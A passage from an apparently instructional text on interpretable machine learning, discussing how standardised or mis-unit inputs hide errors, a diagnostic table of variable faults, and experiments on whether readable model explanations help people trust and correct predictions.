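On standardised axes, every one of these curves would have had the same shape, but most of the clues would have been lost. If sodium has a mean of 139 and a standard deviation of 5, the risk turns at 2.2, a value that a doctor would not recognise and that would differ between the three sets of records. The loss would have been worse for heart rate. Suppose the 9 per cent of patients with a recorded rate averaged 130 beats a minute, with a standard deviation of 15, and the rest were entered as 0. The mean across all patients is then about 12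 and the standard deviation 37. A rate of 0, which anyone would question in a living patient, becomes −0.3, which looks ordinary.

The model didn't need standardised inputs because it was built from decision trees, which split the data at thresholds and work equally well in any unit. Trees can also represent a sudden jump, which smoother models tend to blur. Grouping ages into ranges, as medical experts did for the logistic regression, also hides jumps. One range ran from 64 to 68 and hid the jump at 67. Using the experts' ranges for all continuous inputs also lowered the AUC of the curve-based model by about 0.01.

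### From symptom to cause

Different faults can produce the same first symptom, so the last column of the table gives a check that helps to tell them apart.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Values are wrong by a constant factor, such as 1,000 or 10.76 | Wrong unit | Fit a line to independent measurements; the slope gives the factor |
| Values are off by a constant amount, or many cases share an impossible value such as a heart rate of 0 | Wrong zero, or a code for "not measured" | Look at the intercept of the same line; count the repeated values and ask how people recorded them |
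| The variable passed its tests at first, but its values or their meaning have since shifted | Drifted scale, after a change in the model, its stored constants or the data source | Rerun stored cases with known answers; repeat the comparison on new cases |
| The model is more accurate than the true values of its concepts allow, or true corrections make it worse | Leaked information | Compare it with a model trained on the true values; round the concepts; correct them one at a time |
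| The unit and range are right, but the variable moves at the wrong season, place or sign | The variable is doing another's job, such as standing in for treatment or for a missing store | Compare it with measurements of both quantities; change one while holding the other fixed |
| A curve jumps or turns at a round number | People changed their treatment or their recording there | Plot how often they gave the treatment against the same variable, in its original unit |

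## What readable variables do to people's trust and judgement

An expert with time to study a model's curves can find a fault like the one about asthma, but most people who use a model have only a few minutes to make a decision. Experiments with such people show that readable variables help them predict a model's output, but don't reliably help them notice when it is badly wrong.

### Apartment prices with a visible model

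Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, recruited 3,800 people online for four randomised experiments. Participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and, with one exception, the same rounded prediction. The researchers varied whether the model had two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or all eight, and whether participants could see its coefficients, in units such as dollars per bathroom.

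In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then went through twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. A comparison group worked without a model.

The people who saw the two-input model's coefficients were the best at guessing its predictions, while those who saw eight coefficients were the worst, worse even than those who saw none. Similarly, *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) asked 1,000 people to work out models' outputs by hand and found that accuracy fell as the number of operations rose.

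Being able to guess the model's predictions did not make people follow them more closely. On the ten ordinary apartments, people's estimates were about as far from the model's predictions whether they had the visible two-input model or the hidden eight-input one. Both groups would have done better to follow the model more closely, because its average error was smaller than theirs.

The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one bathroom. People who saw the coefficients corrected this excessive prediction less than people who did not. The other apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, was real and had a known sale price. People again made worse estimates when they could see the coefficients, and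 those without any model did best.

The coefficient that caused the error was easy to read. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used it to choose the unusual apartments, since anyone looking for a weakness in the model can see that 350,000 dollars is a lot for a third bathroom. But it did not help the people who were trying to price one apartment.

Participants might have found New York prices too unfamiliar to judge, so for the second experiment the researchers divided prices and maintenance fees by ten, which brought them close to typical American levels. They also divided the coefficients by ten, except the one for the maintenance fee, which is in dollars of price per dollar of fee and so stays the same. The main results hardly changed, so more familiar amounts did not solve the problem.

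### Why participants overlooked the bathrooms

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose two explanations. A display full of coefficients may distract people from the apartment. People may also have stayed close to their earlier guess of the model's prediction, which was still on the screen. Those who saw the two-input model's coefficients were good at guessing its predictions, so when the model overpriced an apartment, their guess may have been too high as well.

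The last two experiments changed the procedure to test these ideas.

| Experiment | Participants | Procedure | Effect of visible coefficients on correcting the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Guess the prediction, see it, estimate the price | Less correction for the three-bathroom apartment |
| 2 | 750 | The same, with prices divided by ten | Less correction for the three-bathroom apartment |
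| 3 | 1,000 | Estimate every price before hearing about the model, then revise | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | See the prediction, estimate the price; half the participants get a warning | Less correction without the warning; no significant difference with it |

The third experiment also measured the *weight of advice*, which is how far people moved their estimates towards the model's prediction. Someone who first estimates 800,000 dollars, sees a prediction of 1,200,000 and settles on 1,000,000 has moved half the way, so the weight is 0.5. The weight did not differ significantly between the visible two-input model and the hidden eight-input one. Calling the hidden model a "human expert" made no significant difference either.

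In the fourth experiment, participants no longer guessed the model's prediction, so such a guess could not influence their own estimates. Visible coefficients still made them correct the model less, which suggests that guessing did not fully explain this effect in the earlier experiments. A warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms improved people's estimates and removed most of the harm from the visible coefficients.

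This result is consistent with information overload but doesn't prove it, because a message pointing out the odd feature should help people whatever made them miss it. The warning also requires software that recognises unusual cases. The researchers suggest two measures that don't. Users could make their own estimate before they see the model, or the coefficients could stay hidden until someone asks for them.

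### Explanations with "−0.58 bedrooms"

All the visible coefficients in those experiments were in ordinary units. To evaluate Pyreal, their system for translating explanations, Zytek and colleagues compared readable explanations with model-ready ones, which use normalised values and one-hot columns. They showed 94 people explanations of predictions about Californian house prices and Portuguese students' exam results. Each participant saw one dataset in readable form and the other in model-ready form, and rated the usefulness of ten explanations from 1 to 5.

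| Participants | Readable | Model-ready |
|---|---|---|
| 28 with little data experience | 3.06 | 2.40 |
| 36 with more data experience | 2.73 | 3.01 |
| 30 who worked in real estate (house prices only) | 2.88 | 2.72 |

The readable form helped the intended audience most, but they still gave it only a middling score. Of the 23 people with little data experience who said what made a model-ready explanation less useful, 21 had trouble with the features or the normalised values. One asked what "−0.58 bedrooms" meant. A participant from the real estate group wondered whether −0.62 meant that a home had less than one room.

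Converting a variable back to its original unit did not always make its meaning clear. Each row of the housing data described a whole block, but one real estate worker took a row to describe a single home and could not understand why it would have 190 bedrooms. A label such as "190 bedrooms in this block" might have prevented the confusion.

In a second study, 20 new participants saw both forms side by side. The 12 with little machine-learning experience preferred the readable form in 110 of 120 comparisons, and the 8 with more experience preferred it in 61 of 80. Their preference seems to contradict the experienced participants' ratings in the first study, but people may judge a format differently when they can see the alternative.

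Both studies measured usefulness by what participants said, and participants made no decisions that could turn out right or wrong. Readers of the translated explanations questioned the model's reasoning in seven comments, compared with one for the other form, for example because income seemed to affect the price too much, but nobody checked whether those criticisms were correct. The two forms also differed in names, categories and the way they gave locations, so we can't tell from the results how much of the benefit came from undoing the scaling. Measuring that would require keeping the names and layout the same and changing only the numbers, for example from standard deviations to numbers of bedrooms.

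### Child-welfare screeners and wrong scores

In the *Sibyl* study, Zytek and colleagues tested explanations on 13 child-welfare screeners and 12 data or social scientists. Participants read descriptions of seven cases, saw a risk score with explanations, and decided whether to investigate. The screeners called the list of risk and protective factors helpful in 92 per cent of their case analyses. They called a page for trying out changed values, which explained the same model, helpful in only 16 per cent.

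Zytek and colleagues also asked what made participants trust the model more or less. The most common reason for trusting it, given in 10 of 41 such answers, was that the score agreed with the screener's own judgement. A screener who trusts the score only when it agrees will learn little from it. Others cited the number of factors listed, which is a poor guide to whether the score is right. The factor values were synthetic, so there were no real outcomes to check the decisions against.

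*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to study real decisions made with a similar tool, which scores each referral from 1 to 20. For some time, database queries wrongly returned zeros for some of the tool's inputs, so screeners saw scores that were too high or too low. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions.

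The screeners paid attention to the tool. They investigated 58 per cent of the highest-risk cases before the county introduced it and 71 per cent afterwards. But they did not rely on it alone. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score should have been higher and around 30 per cent of the rest. When social workers visited the families, they opened a case for more than half of those with an underestimated score and 15 per cent of the others.

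Screeners were less successful with scores that were too high. When the tool wrongly marked a case for mandatory investigation, they investigated it 57 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for all cases with that mark. Screeners needed a supervisor's approval to overrule the mark.

These figures don't show that anyone noticed the fault. Screeners could hear the call and read the original records, and the facts that should have raised the score may have worried them anyway. The tool displayed only the score, not the inputs. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, showing the inputs might have helped screeners spot the zeros, or it might have led them to rely on the summary and stop reading the records. A readable explanation can therefore help people find errors only if they still have something to compare it with.

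### Numbers in familiar terms

Experiments on news readers give more direct evidence that familiar units help. Barrio, Goldstein and Hofman (2016), in *Improving Comprehension of Numbers in the News*, added short sentences that put a measurement into perspective with a ratio, a rank or a change of unit. In three randomised experiments with over 3,200 participants, these sentences helped people recall measurements they had read, estimate ones they had not, and detect ones that the researchers had altered.

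Riederer, Hofman and Goldstein (2018), in *To Put That in Perspective*, give the example that 695,000 square kilometres is about the size of Texas. Cao, Spatharioti and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing scalable strategies for generating numerical perspectives*, point out that the best comparison depends on the context. Texas is little help to readers who don't know its size, so a builder should choose comparisons that the intended readers know.

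Showing fewer digits can also help readers. *Round Numbers Can Sharpen Cognition* (Nguyen, Hofman and Goldstein, 2022) reports a randomised experiment in which people who had read round numbers later came closer to the precise values than people who had read the precise values. If a model is typically wrong by 25,000 euros, "about 310,000 euros" also reflects its accuracy better than "309,874 euros".

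Familiar terms helped people find errors in the news experiments, but visible coefficients did not help them do so in the apartment experiments. This may be because news readers had to understand one measurement at a time, while the apartment buyers' task involved eight facts, several coefficients and a prediction.

### Trust and warranted trust

Trust here means a person's willingness to rely on a model. It is *warranted* to the extent that the person has good reason to do so in the case at hand. A useful sign of warranted trust is that people accept correct predictions and reject wrong ones.

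A measure of overall trust can favour readers who accept a model's predictions equally often whether they are right or wrong. Suppose that 10 of 100 predictions are badly wrong. One group of readers accepts 90 per cent of both the correct and the wrong predictions, while another accepts 80 per cent of the correct ones and 20 per cent of the wrong ones. The first group would score higher on overall trust because it accepts 90 predictions and the second accepts 74, but the first group accepts 9 wrong predictions and the second only 2.

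The apartment buyers relied on the model too little for ordinary apartments and too much for unusual ones, so raising or lowering their trust in general would have fixed one problem and worsened the other. Their reported trust was also a poor guide to their behaviour. In the first experiment, participants reported a quarter of a point more confidence, on a five-point scale, in the visible two-input model than in the hidden eight-input one, but followed both equally closely.

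Familiar units make impossible values easy to notice, but they can also make plausible errors more convincing. Suppose a clerk enters a seven-year-old house as 70 years old. If the explanation gives its age as 1.5 standard deviations, most readers can't judge whether that is right, and a careful one may look up the record. "Age 70 years" sounds as though somebody has checked it, and plenty of houses are that old. If the clerk enters 700 instead, almost anyone will object to a 700-year-old house in a modern suburb.

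None of these experiments measured how often plausible errors gain credibility in this way. The nearest evidence is about numbers in general. Appelman's *Numbers in News Articles*, an experiment with 300 people, found that several readers struggled to recall or recognise the numbers and mathematical errors in articles. Readers who thought they had seen numbers rated the content more highly, whether or not the article contained any.

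### A test with planted errors

A team can find out how its own readers behave by planting unit errors in a practice set. In the house-price model, for example, distances have a mean of 2,000 metres and a standard deviation of 1,500 metres. For a house with four rooms that is 1,500 metres from the station, the correct price is 310,000 euros.

| Planted error | Distance in metres, as shown | Distance in standard deviations, as shown | Predicted price |
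|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,500 | −0.33 | 310,000 euros |
| The value is in kilometres | 1.5 | −1.33 | 340,000 euros |
| The value is in feet | 4,921 | 1.95 | 242,000 euros |
| The value is in yards | 1,640 | −0.24 | 307,000 euros |

The kilometre error is easy to see when the distance is shown in metres. The feet error produces a plausible distance, so readers can find it only if they know the address or look at a map. The yard error changes the price by less than 1 per cent, so missing it matters little. A good practice set contains mostly errors that would change a decision, some with impossible values and some with plausible ones.

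With 12 readers, the team might prepare 24 houses, 8 of which contain an error. Each reader sees 12 houses in metres and 12 in standard deviations, with four errors in each set, and half the readers see the same sets with the units swapped. Readers should have their usual maps and records, and should know that some cases may contain errors, but not how many. For each house, they say whether they would use the prediction and, if not, what is wrong with it.

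The team then compares three results for each format:

- the *detection rate*, which is the share of planted errors that readers reject for the right reason
- the *false-alarm rate*, which is the share of correct cases that they reject
- the median time per house

The false-alarm rate matters because a reader who rejects every house will also catch every error. A few of the correct houses should be unusual, such as one that really is 9,000 metres from the station, to show whether readers are finding errors or just rejecting anything odd.

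With 12 readers and four errors per format, there are 48 chances to detect an error in each format, but one careful reader can account for several of the successes. Counting how many readers did better with each format is therefore safer. If the formats worked equally well and no reader tied, a split of 10 to 2 or more lopsided would occur only about 4 per cent of the time. With a split of 7 to 5, the team would need more readers before choosing a format on this basis.

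The team could use the same houses to test a remedy. They could ask half of a new group to estimate each price before seeing the model's prediction, then check whether that half catches more of the errors with feet and how much longer they take.
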